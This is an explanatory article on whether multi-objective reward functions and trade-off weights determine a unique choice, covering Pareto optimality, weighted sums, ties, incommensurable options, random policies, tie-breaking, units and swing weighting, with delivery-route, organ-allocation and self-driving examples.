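# Whether multi-objective reward functions and trade-off weights yield determinate choices

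## What it means for a choice to be determinate

In a multi-objective decision problem, an agent pursues several objectives, and usually no option does best on all of them. For example, a dam operator wants more hydropower, fewer irrigation shortfalls and a lower risk of floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. In artificial intelligence, such problems arise mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers commonly combine all the objectives into a single number, often a weighted sum. Philosophers and economists study the same problem in people whose values conflict. In both fields, it is an open question how often the objectives and weights single out one option,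 and whether anything makes those weights the right ones.

A small example is enough to state the problem. A delivery vehicle can take three routes to a customer, and its engineers score each route for speed and for safety, with higher numbers better:

- A = (9, 1), fast and risky
- B = (4, 4), middling on both
- C = (1, 9), slow and safe

Each of these numbers is a reward term, a score for one objective. An option Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. B would dominate a fourth route D = (4, 3), since B is just as fast and a little safer, so someone who cares only about speed and safety has no reason to take D. None of A, B and C dominates another. Going from A to B gains three points of safety but loses five of speed, and going from B to C gains five points of safety but loses three of speed. All three routes are therefore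 Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route dominates them. The two objectives are enough to rule out D but not to choose among A, B and C.

### From reward terms to a single number

A weight is the number that multiplies a reward term before the terms are added. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety, so that a route's score is w × speed + (1 − w) × safety. With w = 0.7, A scores 6.6, B scores 4 and C scores 3.4, so A scores highest. The weights act as an exchange rate, so at w = 0.7 one point of speed is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of safety.

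The weighted sum is one kind of scalarisation, which is any function that turns several reward terms into one number. Another kind takes the lower of a route's two scores, which gives A a 1, B a 4 and C a 1, so B wins. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent that learns from a single reward number has to maximise either one of its competing objectives or some scalarised combination of them. They also note that some Pareto-optimal options do not win under any linear weighting. B is one such option.

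Most agents make many decisions in a row, so the thing to evaluate is usually a policy: a rule that gives, for each state the agent may find itself in, the probability of each action. Its expected return is the average sum of rewards it earns. With several objectives this is a list of numbers, one for each:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, each r is the list of reward terms received at one step, E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the vehicle takes A on its first trip and C on its second, and γ is 0.9, the return is (9, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 9) = (9.9, 9.1). If it makes one trip and chooses between A and C by a fair coin toss, the expected return is (5, 5), which dominates B, although no single trip gives that return. So B is Pareto-optimal among the three routes but not once the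 engineers allow random policies, which is one reason to state the set of options before asking whether a choice among them is determinate.

The outcomes of all Pareto-optimal options make up the Pareto front, though usage varies slightly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term for the undominated policies, while *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls those policies the Pareto set and the values they achieve the Pareto front.

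With one reward term, any two policies can be compared by expected return, and either one is higher or they tie. Hayes and colleagues explain that with two or more terms the order is only partial, and finding the best policy requires information about how to prioritise the objectives. A scalarisation supplies that information and makes the order total.

### Preference relations

Philosophers and economists usually start from comparisons between options and introduce numbers later, if at all. A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options X and Y, whether the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if the agent regards X as at least as good as Y but does not regard Y as at least as good as X. An agent is indifferent between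 X and Y if the agent regards each as at least as good as the other.

Theorists commonly impose two conditions on the preference relation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who finds neither A nor C better, but also denies that they are equally good, has incomplete preferences. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity and cannot settle on a route, because they would always rather take another. Any scalarisation satisfies both conditions because numbers are ordered completely and transitively. If preferences violate either condition, no utility function assigns one option a higher number than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it, and equal numbers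 exactly when the agent is indifferent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a choice function to get from preferences to a choice. The function takes a set of options and returns those the agent has not ruled out, which may be more than one. For example, two friends might narrow three restaurants down to two and see no reason to go to one rather than the other. A choice function can return the best options, meaning those at least as good as every alternative, or the undominated options, meaning those to which the agent strictly prefers nothing. If the vehicle's only preferences come from Pareto dominance, none of A, B and C is best, but all three are undominated.

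A choice is determinate when the options, the objectives and the rule together single out exactly one option. A complete ranking, which compares every pair of options, does not guarantee this because two options can tie for first. A choice can also be determinate without a complete ranking. For example, someone who prefers A to every other option has a determinate choice even if they never decide how B compares with C.

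### Three questions

The phrase "yields a determinate choice" runs together three questions that have different answers.

1. Does a given rule for combining the objectives return exactly one option?
2. Is there one right rule, or one right set of weights?
3. Does a system that engineers trained on the rule behave as the rule prescribes?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a real case in which the answer to question 1 is yes and question 2 stays open. Sharing donated livers over a wider area gives sicker patients access wherever they live, but it also lengthens transport and puts the organs at greater risk. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US registry data. One candidate policy ranks all patients in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone sets the penalty,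 the policy is what Wang calls a "fully determinate allocation rule", because it produces one ranking for each organ. But setting the penalty means trading off lives against geographic fairness. For each policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how transplants were distributed across levels of severity. They showed which policies were dominated and left the choice among the others to transplant policymakers.

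Self-driving cars work similarly. At every time step, a planning module scores candidate trajectories with a weighted sum of terms such as safety, comfort and progress, and picks the best one. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, without convening a policy community. According to Wang, no one claims that the resulting weights express a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Such a planner can be fully determinate even if the only justification for its weights is that the car drove well in testing.

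Question 3 is about the trained system, and answering the other two questions well does not settle it. Transplant officials could agree on the ideal penalty and install software that computes it exactly, but a vehicle that has to learn its policy from experience may not learn the ideal one.

### Four ways for determinacy to fail

**Ties.** At w = 0.5, A and C both score 5 and B scores 4, so the rule returns two routes. Every random mixture of A and C also has an expected score of 5, so infinitely many policies are optimal. Ties can also occur with a single objective, where, as Hayes and colleagues note, several policies may share the one optimal value. A tie is the mildest failure because every way of breaking it gives the same score. A small change in the scores can also remove it. If A's speed rises from 9 to 9.2, its score becomes 5.1 and A is the only optimal route.

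With w = 0.4 the vehicle takes C, which scores 5.8 against A's 4.2. With w = 0.6 the two scores are swapped and it takes A. Each rule is determinate, but there may be no fact or reason that favours 0.4 over 0.6. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought this was normal: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". On his view, people assign the weights in the act of deciding rather than discovering them. Wang uses a thought experiment to distinguish this from ignorance and disagreement. Imagine that all experts in ethics agree, with full certainty, on which values matter and how to combine them in general. They could still agree that a range of precise weights is permissible. More research would not narrow the range, because there is no true weight to find.

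Two options are **unranked** when neither is better and they are not equal. Many authors call such options incommensurable. A small improvement can distinguish them from a tie. If routes A and C are tied, making A slightly faster makes it better than C, whereas if they are unranked, a slightly faster A may still be neither better nor worse than C. The distinction matters in practice because tossing a coin is a natural response to any lack of preference, but *Randomization vs. Selection*, a paper in *Management Science*, shows that systematically doing so between options the agent cannot compare may lead to a chain of decisions that loses money.

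Some philosophers would treat unfixed weights and unranked options as a single failure. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on whom Wang draws, hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. If they are right, A and C are unranked because the permissible weights disagree about them. The distinction is still useful at the start, since unfixed weights are a matter of the rule rather than the options, and some philosophers accept that options can be unranked without explaining this by unfixed weights.

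Pareto-optimality is no evidence that options are unranked. A and C would both be Pareto-optimal whether they were equal, unranked, or one were clearly better overall. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Each option beats the other on some objective, so both are Pareto-optimal, but nobody finds the choice hard.

A system's behaviour can vary even when its rule prescribes a single choice. At w = 0.7 the rule prescribes A, with no tie and no dispute about the weights. Yet if engineers train two vehicles on this rule, one might learn to take A and the other C. Or a single vehicle might learn a policy that takes A on nine trips in ten and C on the tenth. That vehicle's expected score would be 6.28, below the 6.6 it would get from always taking A. In both cases the objectives and weights determine the choice, but the trained vehicles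 do not reliably make it, and further argument about the value of safety would not change that.

### Output without a settled choice

A program that has to return a route will return one even if its objectives don't single one out. Programs usually find the highest score with a function called argmax, which gives the position of the largest number in a list. According to the documentation of NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, argmax returns the position of the first entry when several share the maximum. At w = 0.5, then, a vehicle takes route A if its software lists the routes as A, B, C, and route C if a programmer lists them as C, B, A.

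Other software breaks ties differently, so trivial programming details decide which way the vehicle goes in a tie. On one type of chip, the argmax in the machine-learning framework MindSpore may not return the first of several equal maxima. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of the PyTorch library reported that version 1.6 returned the last position from a list of four equal values. Someone replied that, as far as they recalled, later versions had fixed this.

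The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished between choosing and picking in people. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes them as saying that we speak of choosing when taking an option is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. Taking one of two identical soup cans from a shelf is picking. By this standard, the vehicle chooses A at w = 0.7 and picks A at w = 0.5, although an observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

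This makes it risky to infer preferences from behaviour alone. The simplest method in economics counts X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent takes X from some set that also contains Y. If a vehicle always takes A because A comes first in the list, this method yields a strict preference for A over C that is not in the vehicle's objectives. People can also make the same choice for different reasons. In Wang's example, someone who goes to Lisbon when they could have gone to Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the two incommensurable and picked one, or come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over.

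Random output doesn't reliably show that options are unranked, either. A policy that gives A and C equal probability might seem to reflect unranked options, but Wang points out that probabilities also spread out when options are equally good or when there is uncertainty.

Engineers can test for some of this by shuffling the list of routes. If the vehicle then changes its route, the objectives did not determine the choice. A vehicle that keeps to A has passed only a weak test, because its software might break ties by route name, which shuffling doesn't change. Shuffling also can't show whether the weights are justified. At w = 0.7 the vehicle takes A however the list is ordered, but whether it should depends on why someone chose 0.7.

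## Weighted sums with the weights fixed

Once the engineers fix w, each route's two scores become one number:

- A: 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w
- B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C: 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

A beats C when w is above 0.5, C beats A when w is below 0.5, and both score 5 when w is exactly 0.5. B never comes first because it always scores 4, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5. B beats A only when w is below 0.375 and beats C only when w is above 0.625.

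Plotted against w, A's score is a rising line and C's is a falling one, so the best available score forms a V with its lowest point at w = 0.5. Problems with a sequence of decisions have a similar graph. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted return is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, so its graph consists of flat pieces and bends only upwards. The same policy stays best along each piece, and two or more policies tie at each bend.

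### When there is exactly one winner

A finite list of options always has a highest weighted score, which an agent can find by going down the list and keeping whichever option has scored highest so far. An infinite set may have no highest score. If the vehicle could tune route A to any speed score below 9, every setting would score lower than a slightly faster one.

A weighted sum has a maximum in the standard case, with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, even though an agent that may randomise has infinitely many policies. The weights turn the list of rewards at each step into a single reward. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that, with a single reward, some deterministic policy attains the optimal value. The agent therefore only has to search the deterministic policies, which are finite in number. With three actions in each of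 ten states, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies.

Having a maximum doesn't rule out a tie, but ties are rare among the possible weights. Take two options X = (x₁, x₂) and Y = (y₁, y₂). They tie when

w(x₁ − y₁) + (1 − w)(x₂ − y₂) = 0.

This is a linear equation in w, so it has at most one solution unless X and Y have identical scores, in which case they tie at every weight. If n options all have different scores, ties occur at no more than n(n − 1)/2 weights. The three routes reach this limit of three, since A ties with B at 0.375, B with C at 0.625, and A with C at 0.5. Only the tie at 0.5 affects the choice, because at each of the other two weights the remaining route wins with a score of 6.

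Such a set of weights has measure zero, meaning that intervals with an arbitrarily small total length can cover it. If w were drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a tie would be zero. With three objectives, the possible weights fill a triangle, and the weights at which two different options tie form at most a line segment, which has no area.

Engineers don't draw weights at random, though. If they choose among 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, one of the eleven possible weights produces a tie, and it is the one they would probably try first if they had no reason to favour either objective. Equal weights are a common starting point. For example, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, begin training with the same weight on every objective before they vary the weights. Whole-number scores also make exact ties more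 likely than measured ones do. (That A and C tie at 0.5 rather than some other weight depends on the units in which the engineers score speed and safety.)

Near-ties are more of a practical problem than exact ties. At w = 0.49, C wins by 5.08 to 4.92, and at w = 0.51, A wins by the same margin. A change of 0.02 in the weight therefore moves the vehicle from a route with a safety score of 9 to one with a safety score of 1, although the winning score hardly changes. At w = 0.7, the weight could fall by almost 0.2 before the vehicle switched to C.

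How much a jump matters depends on whether there is a correct weight. Suppose the correct weight is 0.49 and the engineers use 0.51 by mistake. The vehicle takes A when it should take C, but by the correct weight it loses only 0.16 points. In general, for these routes, the loss is never more than 16 times the error in the weight, so a small error causes only a small loss. But if no weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is more correct than any other, we can't rely on the loss being small. Judged by a weight of 0.4, which would be just as reasonable as 0.51, the switch to A loses 1.6 points.

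### Options that no weight selects

B loses at every weight because it lies below the straight segment from A to C on a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. The best route is the last one this line touches as it slides up and to the right. Because B is below the segment, the line passes B before it passes at least one of the others, whatever its slope.

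The midpoint of A and C is (5, 5), and its weighted score is the average of theirs. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so the higher-scoring of A and C scores at least as much as (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives.

The same reasoning gives an exact test for any finite set of options. An option X is best or tied for best under some set of weights, none negative and not all zero, exactly when no weighted average of the options beats X on every objective. The existence of such weights when no average beats X follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result about when a flat surface can divide two convex sets.

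Pareto-optimality is a much weaker condition than passing this test. Suppose B scored b on both objectives. It would be Pareto-optimal among the three routes at any b above 1, because A would be less safe and C slower. But no weight would select it until b reached 5, where all three routes tie at w = 0.5. At b = 5.1, B would win for weights between 0.4875 and 0.5125, and at b = 6 for weights between 0.375 and 0.625. An intermediate option therefore has to be quite good before a weighted sum selects it over a wide range of weights.

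Some researchers have avoided weighted sums for this reason. In *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018), Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret wanted a simulated robot arm to try new movements, collect reward, and stay where its model of the world was accurate. They searched for the whole set of Pareto-optimal policies, partly because a weighted sum misses some of the best trade-offs and partly because finding good weights takes slow trial and error. An engineer who is convinced that B is the right route can't get it by adjusting w, and would need a nonlinear rule, such as ranking routes by the lower of their two scores.

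If every weight in a weighted sum is above zero, the winner is always Pareto-optimal, since any option that dominated it would score higher. If a weight is zero, the winner may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, a route E = (9, 0) would be as fast as A but less safe. At w = 1 safety does not affect the score, so A and E tie, and the vehicle may take E although A dominates it. E is only weakly Pareto-optimal, a term that *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses for policies that no other policy beats on every objective.

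*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) reports tests of agents on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which bigger treasures take more fuel to reach. The agents learned policies that covered the Pareto front well, but some versions produced a few outliers. Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute the outliers to weights near the edge of the range, where the agent ignores fuel completely.

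### What random policies change

If the vehicle takes A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected return is (1 + 8p, 9 − 8p). As p goes from 0 to 1, these returns trace the straight segment from C to A, with a fair coin giving (5, 5). Adding mixtures with B fills in the whole triangle between the three routes. The triangle is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so the dent is gone. The Pareto front is now the segment from A to C.

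For a single choice of route, this follows from how averages work. It is less obvious for an agent that makes many decisions under a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. The agent could toss a coin on the first day and follow policy 1 or policy 2 from then on, but it would have to remember the toss, so its policy would not be stationary. If it instead averages the two policies' action probabilities in every state, its return may not be the average of their returns, because the new policy also changes how often the agent visits each state.

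Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of expected returns is convex even for stationary policies. One of their two proofs uses occupancy measures, an older tool from the theory of decisions under constraints. An occupancy measure is a table that records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each entry by its reward terms and adding up the results gives the policy's return, so averaging two tables averages the two returns. The averaged table still belongs to a stationary policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives that policy's probability of taking each action there.

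The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a process that goes on forever with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. All objectives must share that discount factor, as most work in the field assumes. Every stationary policy must be available, including random ones. A neural network may be unable to represent some of them, and Terekhov and Gulcehre acknowledge that the theory becomes more complicated when it can't represent the optimal ones.

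It follows that any policy that is best for some strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and that any Pareto-optimal policy is best for some non-negative weights, not all zero. Shu and colleagues combine these claims into a single "if and only if" that allows zero weights in both directions, which is slightly too strong, as route E shows.

Lu and colleagues present their result as a correction. For more than a decade, they write, researchers had believed that the set of returns was irregular in shape and that weighted sums therefore missed Pareto-optimal policies. They cite Hayes and colleagues among others. But much of the disagreement disappears once one says which policies the agent may use, and the running example in their own paper illustrates this. It has two states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.5, and an even chance of switching state after every step. Their reward numbers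 imply that the four deterministic policies have these returns from the first state:

- (4, 8.5)
- (6.5, 8)
- (10, 2.5)
- (12.5, 2)

None of the four policies dominates another. Yet no weight selects (10, 2.5), as with route B, because a suitable random policy earns (10, 4.5). The policy at (10, 2.5) is therefore Pareto-optimal if the agent must act deterministically, but not if it may randomise. With w as the weight on the first objective, the weighted sum selects (4, 8.5) when w is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) when w is above 1/2. It therefore selects a compromise, (6.5, 8), for one third of the range of w.

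So with random policies every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weights, but there may be no weights for which it is the only best policy. The fair coin between A and C is best only at w = 0.5, where it ties with every other mixture of the two, even though the mixtures' expected speeds range from 1 to 9. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, such as A or C, while almost all Pareto-optimal policies lie between corners. An engineer who wants the fair coin would have to set w to exactly 0.5, and even then the algorithm might return any policy on the segment between A and C. With even a slight error in the weight, it would return a corner.

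They remedy this by adding a bonus to the reward that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over actions. In their experiments the bonus is entropy, which is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability, multiplied by a number α that sets its strength. They prove that each set of strictly positive weights then has exactly one best return, and that this return changes smoothly with the weights. With α = 1, the jump disappears. At w = 0.5 the vehicle would take A and C on 42% of trips each and B on 16%, and at w = 0.51 it would take A on 46%, C on 39% and B on 15%.

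The bonus achieves this by changing the objective. The vehicle's average return at w = 0.5 is about (4.84, 4.84), a little below the average from choosing between A and C with a fair coin, because the vehicle sometimes takes B. A smaller α keeps the objective closer to the original but makes the policy more sensitive to the weights again. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the largest of four values of α lowered final performance. The bonus also makes only the policy determinate, and the route still varies at random from trip to trip.

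This argument concerns only averages. B gives (4, 4) on every trip, and a customer who can't accept a safety score of 1 on any trip has a good reason to prefer it. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that such preferences matter in applications like autonomous driving, and extends Pareto-optimality from expected returns to the whole distribution of returns. By that kind of standard, B can still be worth choosing even when randomising between A and C is an option.

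### Breaking ties

At w = 0.5 the routes tie, but the vehicle still has to take one. Taking the first tied route on a list, as NumPy's argmax does, is simple and repeatable, but a company with a hundred such vehicles might then send them all down the risky road. Tossing a coin for each vehicle would send about half of them each way. The engineers could also add a rule for ties, such as taking the safer route, which would send every vehicle along C and at least give a reason for the choice.

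None of these methods removes the jump. With the safer-route rule, the vehicle takes C at w = 0.5 and A at w = 0.501. If the engineers treated scores within 0.1 of each other as tied, so that the safer route also won near-ties, the vehicle would still jump from C to A, but just above w = 0.50625.

This isn't a problem for a mathematical rule, because the rule still assigns one route to every weight. A physical device also has to carry out the rule in a limited time. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argued that no device can guarantee a choice between separate options by a fixed deadline if the choice depends on an input that varies continuously.

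His title refers to an old puzzle about an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at x, and P(x) is its position after t seconds. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1. If P is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in x make only tiny changes in P(x), then P takes every value between 0 and 1. So from some starting points the ass is still between the bales after t seconds. This is true for every t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

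Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper that dates from 1976, give a more general proof in three steps.

1. The device's output over time depends continuously on its input over time.
2. One can change any possible input gradually into any other without leaving the set of possible inputs.
3. One can't change a finished decision for one option gradually into a finished decision for another while keeping the decision finished by the deadline throughout.

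Steps 1 and 2 imply that the possible outputs also form a continuous range. By step 3, that range must include outputs in which the device has not decided by the deadline.

The obvious remedies don't solve the problem. If the vehicle is told to take C whenever it can't decide, it must first decide whether it can, which raises the same problem. Letting it choose arbitrarily near a tie doesn't help either, because Lamport's problem is making any choice at all, and both choices are usually acceptable in a near-tie. Random noise makes it almost impossible to keep a device undecided on purpose, but the noise is another input, and it can hold the device at the balance point as easily as push it off.

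Giving up the deadline or the need to choose does help. Lamport considers a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who must pass it on the left or the right. If the driver can't stop, some approaches end in a crash. A driver who can stop can always avoid the tree, but there is no limit on how long the choice might take. A delivery vehicle approaching the fork between A and C is in the same position. Engineers could also have it always take C, but it would then ignore the traffic.

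A program can find the largest of three stored scores in a fixed number of steps, even when two are equal. This is consistent with Lamport's argument, which applies to continuous inputs. Stored numbers are not continuous, because a computer stores each bit as a voltage in one of two separate ranges and doesn't read it while it is changing. The difficulty arises when the computer takes input from outside, for example when it turns a camera signal into numbers or reads a signal that may arrive at any moment. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, a circuit that hasn't settled on either value might put out 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine would treat as 0 and others as 1.

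Engineers manage this by allowing more time. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so after a short wait, a failure to decide is less likely than other kinds of breakdown. Lamport reports that a test circuit built to find the worst inputs can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond take milliseconds. He doesn't know how often human indecision causes accidents, for example at railway crossings, and says only that the probability is very small.

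The argument depends on its assumption of continuity. For devices that obey ordinary differential equations, continuity follows from known theorems under fairly natural conditions, but Lamport and Palais knew of no general result for partial differential equations. Quantum measurements seem to produce discrete outcomes from continuous states. Lamport examined one quantum device and concluded that it would sometimes fail to decide, though he had no general proof. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, a paper on the circuits that make such decisions, adds that one has to prove continuity for a given model rather than assume it, and that some reasonable models combining discrete and continuous variables allow reliable deciders.

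No experiment could settle whether the decision time is really unbounded, since a device that hasn't decided after a week might decide the next day. Lamport concludes that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. This is a reason to let the delivery vehicle slow down before the fork, even if everyone agreed on the right value of w.

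## How weights are set, and why units matter

Two engineers can agree that w should be 0.45 and still send the vehicle down different routes if they measure speed in different units. In the first engineer's units, C scores 5.4 and A scores 4.6, so the vehicle takes C. If the second engineer uses units half as large, every speed score doubles, and A becomes (18, 1) and C becomes (2, 9). With the same weight, A then scores 8.65 and C scores 5.85, so the vehicle takes A even though the roads are the same.

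A weight is therefore an exchange rate between units, not a measure of an objective's importance. At w = 0.45, one point of speed is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, points of safety. If the points of speed are half as large, each should be worth half as much, about 0.41 points of safety, which makes w about 0.29. With that weight, C wins again, by 6.97 to 5.94. Adding a constant to a term, by contrast, doesn't change the order of the routes. If every route gained 5 points of speed, every total would rise by the same amount.

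Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much an agent must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. "Safety matters more than speed" doesn't meet this definition because it gives no amounts. Official documents still often define weights by importance. For example, the *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Concept Paper* from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplants in the United States, defines weights as the "relative importance or priority" of each attribute in a patient's score. The paper also defines a rating scale for each attribute, and the weights mean little without these scales. If a committee stretched one attribute's scale without changing its weight, that attribute would count for more.

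### Rescaling to the available options

A common remedy is to rescale each term so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The choice then no longer depends on which units an engineer uses for speed. Among A, B and C, both terms run from 1 to 9, so A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0.375, 0.375) and C becomes (0, 1). At w = 0.55, A scores highest, with 0.55 against C's 0.45.

But the result now depends on which other routes are available. Suppose the vehicle can also take a long detour, D = (−7, 1), which replaces the D of the first section. A dominates D, so the vehicle would never take it, but D widens the range of speeds from 8 points to 16, which raises C's rescaled speed from 0 to 0.5. C now scores 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.725, while A still scores 0.55, so adding D makes the vehicle switch from A to C.

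Adding D left the weights at 0.55 and 0.45 but changed the exchange rate between speed and safety. Before, one original point of speed added 0.55/8 to the total and one point of safety added 0.45/8, so a point of speed was worth 1.22 points of safety. With D on the list, a point of speed adds only 0.55/16, so it is worth 0.61 points of safety. If the weights had been applied to the original scores, adding D would have made no difference, since A scores 5.4, C scores 4.6 and D scores −3.4.

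Specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of methods for ranking options on several criteria, call it rank reversal when adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Rank reversal can occur in the original version of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds scores from pairwise comparisons and rescales them to sum to one. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to take part in an exercise that uses this method. The exercise ranks attributes, not patients, so adding a patient to the list would not reverse the order of two others in this way.

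A new option is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind. If the engineers learned from D that traffic was worse than they had thought, they might decide to give speed a different weight. In the example, though, the exchange rate changed without anyone deciding to change it.

The simplest fix is to choose the range in advance, say from −10 to 10 for speed, and keep it whatever routes are available. The US committee for lung transplants did something similar. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe rating scales that convert each attribute of a patient to a number between 0 and 1, some linearly and some not. Fixed ranges are still somewhat arbitrary, but they keep the exchange rate constant, so people can argue about it. (Some training algorithms rescale rewards as they go, which can shift the exchange rate again.)

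### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way of asking people for weights that takes the ranges into account. For the delivery routes, it would go like this:

1. Fix the worst and best level of each objective, here 1 and 9 for both.
2. Ask a manager to imagine a route that is worst on both, (1, 1), and to say which objective they would raise to its best level if they could raise only one.
3. Give that improvement, or swing, 100 points, and ask how many points the other swing deserves.
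4. Divide each number by the total.

Suppose the manager would raise safety first and gives the speed swing 60 points. The weights are then 100/160 = 0.625 for safety and 0.375 for speed. Since both ranges are 8 points long, these weights also apply to the original scores. Route C wins with a weighted score of 6, while each of the other routes scores 4.

If D joins the list, the interviewer has to ask again. The speed swing doubles, so a manager who values every point of speed equally should now give it 120 points. The new weights are about 0.455 for safety and 0.545 for speed, and the exchange rate between points on the original scales does not change. Rescaling to the available range does no harm if the weights are adjusted to match. In practice, people tend to adjust them too little, as if they were still judging importance in general.

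The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the "critical element" of the method, partly because it lets a group see how robust its choice is. In the example, C would still have won if the manager had given the speed swing any number below 100, so a manager who hesitates between 50 and 70 doesn't need to settle on one.

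Swing weighting requires the criteria to be independent in value. A weighted sum adds the value of speed to the value of safety, so raising speed from 1 to 9 has to be worth the same at every level of safety. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, note that the additive form rules out interactions in value between criteria, and they call non-independent criteria a serious trap. The manager above might think speed nearly worthless where the vehicle will probably crash, but valuable on a safe road. The interview wouldn't reveal this, because the interviewer asks about speed only when safety is at its worst. The interviewer can check by asking the speed question again with safety at 9. If the answer changes, no weights on these two terms fully represent the manager's values.

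Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give an example in which the condition fails completely. Suppose a trip counts as a success only if the car arrives and doesn't collide with anything. Arriving then has value only if there is no collision, but a weighted sum gives it the same value either way. With three or more terms, theorists usually require that the trade-off between some of them not depend on the levels of the rest. For example, how much speed a passenger would give up for safety shouldn't depend on how comfortable the seats are.

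Sometimes the problem is the reward term itself rather than its weight. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress by the share of the route a car has covered. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway averages 0.5 on this measure, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels, but no weight on this measure can separate the two.

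If a person has a definite exchange rate and the independence condition holds, swing weighting can find that rate. But it will also produce a number for someone who has only a vague idea, and it can't show whether one manager's 60 is more correct than another's 90. Some philosophers think that in such cases no precise weight is correct.

### Tuning against test scenarios

Engineers of self-driving vehicles usually set the planner's weights by adjusting them until the car drives well in test scenarios. Wang notes that much of the research on such planners is about how sensitive they are to the weights and which ranges of weights work across driving conditions. This is a sensible way to make a planner reliable, but many different sets of weights can pass the same tests.

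Each scenario gives an inequality that w must satisfy. If the engineers want C from among A, B and C, then w must be below 0.5. If in another scenario they want a route with scores (6, 2) rather than one with (2, 4), then w must be above 1/3. Every weight between 1/3 and 1/2 passes both tests. But if the vehicle must then choose between (6, 3) and (3, 5), it takes the faster route with w = 0.45 and the safer one with w = 0.35, and the tests give no reason to prefer either weight. Tests can also show that no weight produces the choices the engineers want, for instance if they insist on B in the first scenario.

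The most useful scenarios distinguish between the remaining candidate weights, and they don't have to be difficult to drive. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm chose new scenarios for simulated designers whose true weights the researchers knew. This produced better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or by difficulty. One revealing scenario was a fairly empty road with two human-driven vehicles, where the proposed reward led the autonomous car to crash.

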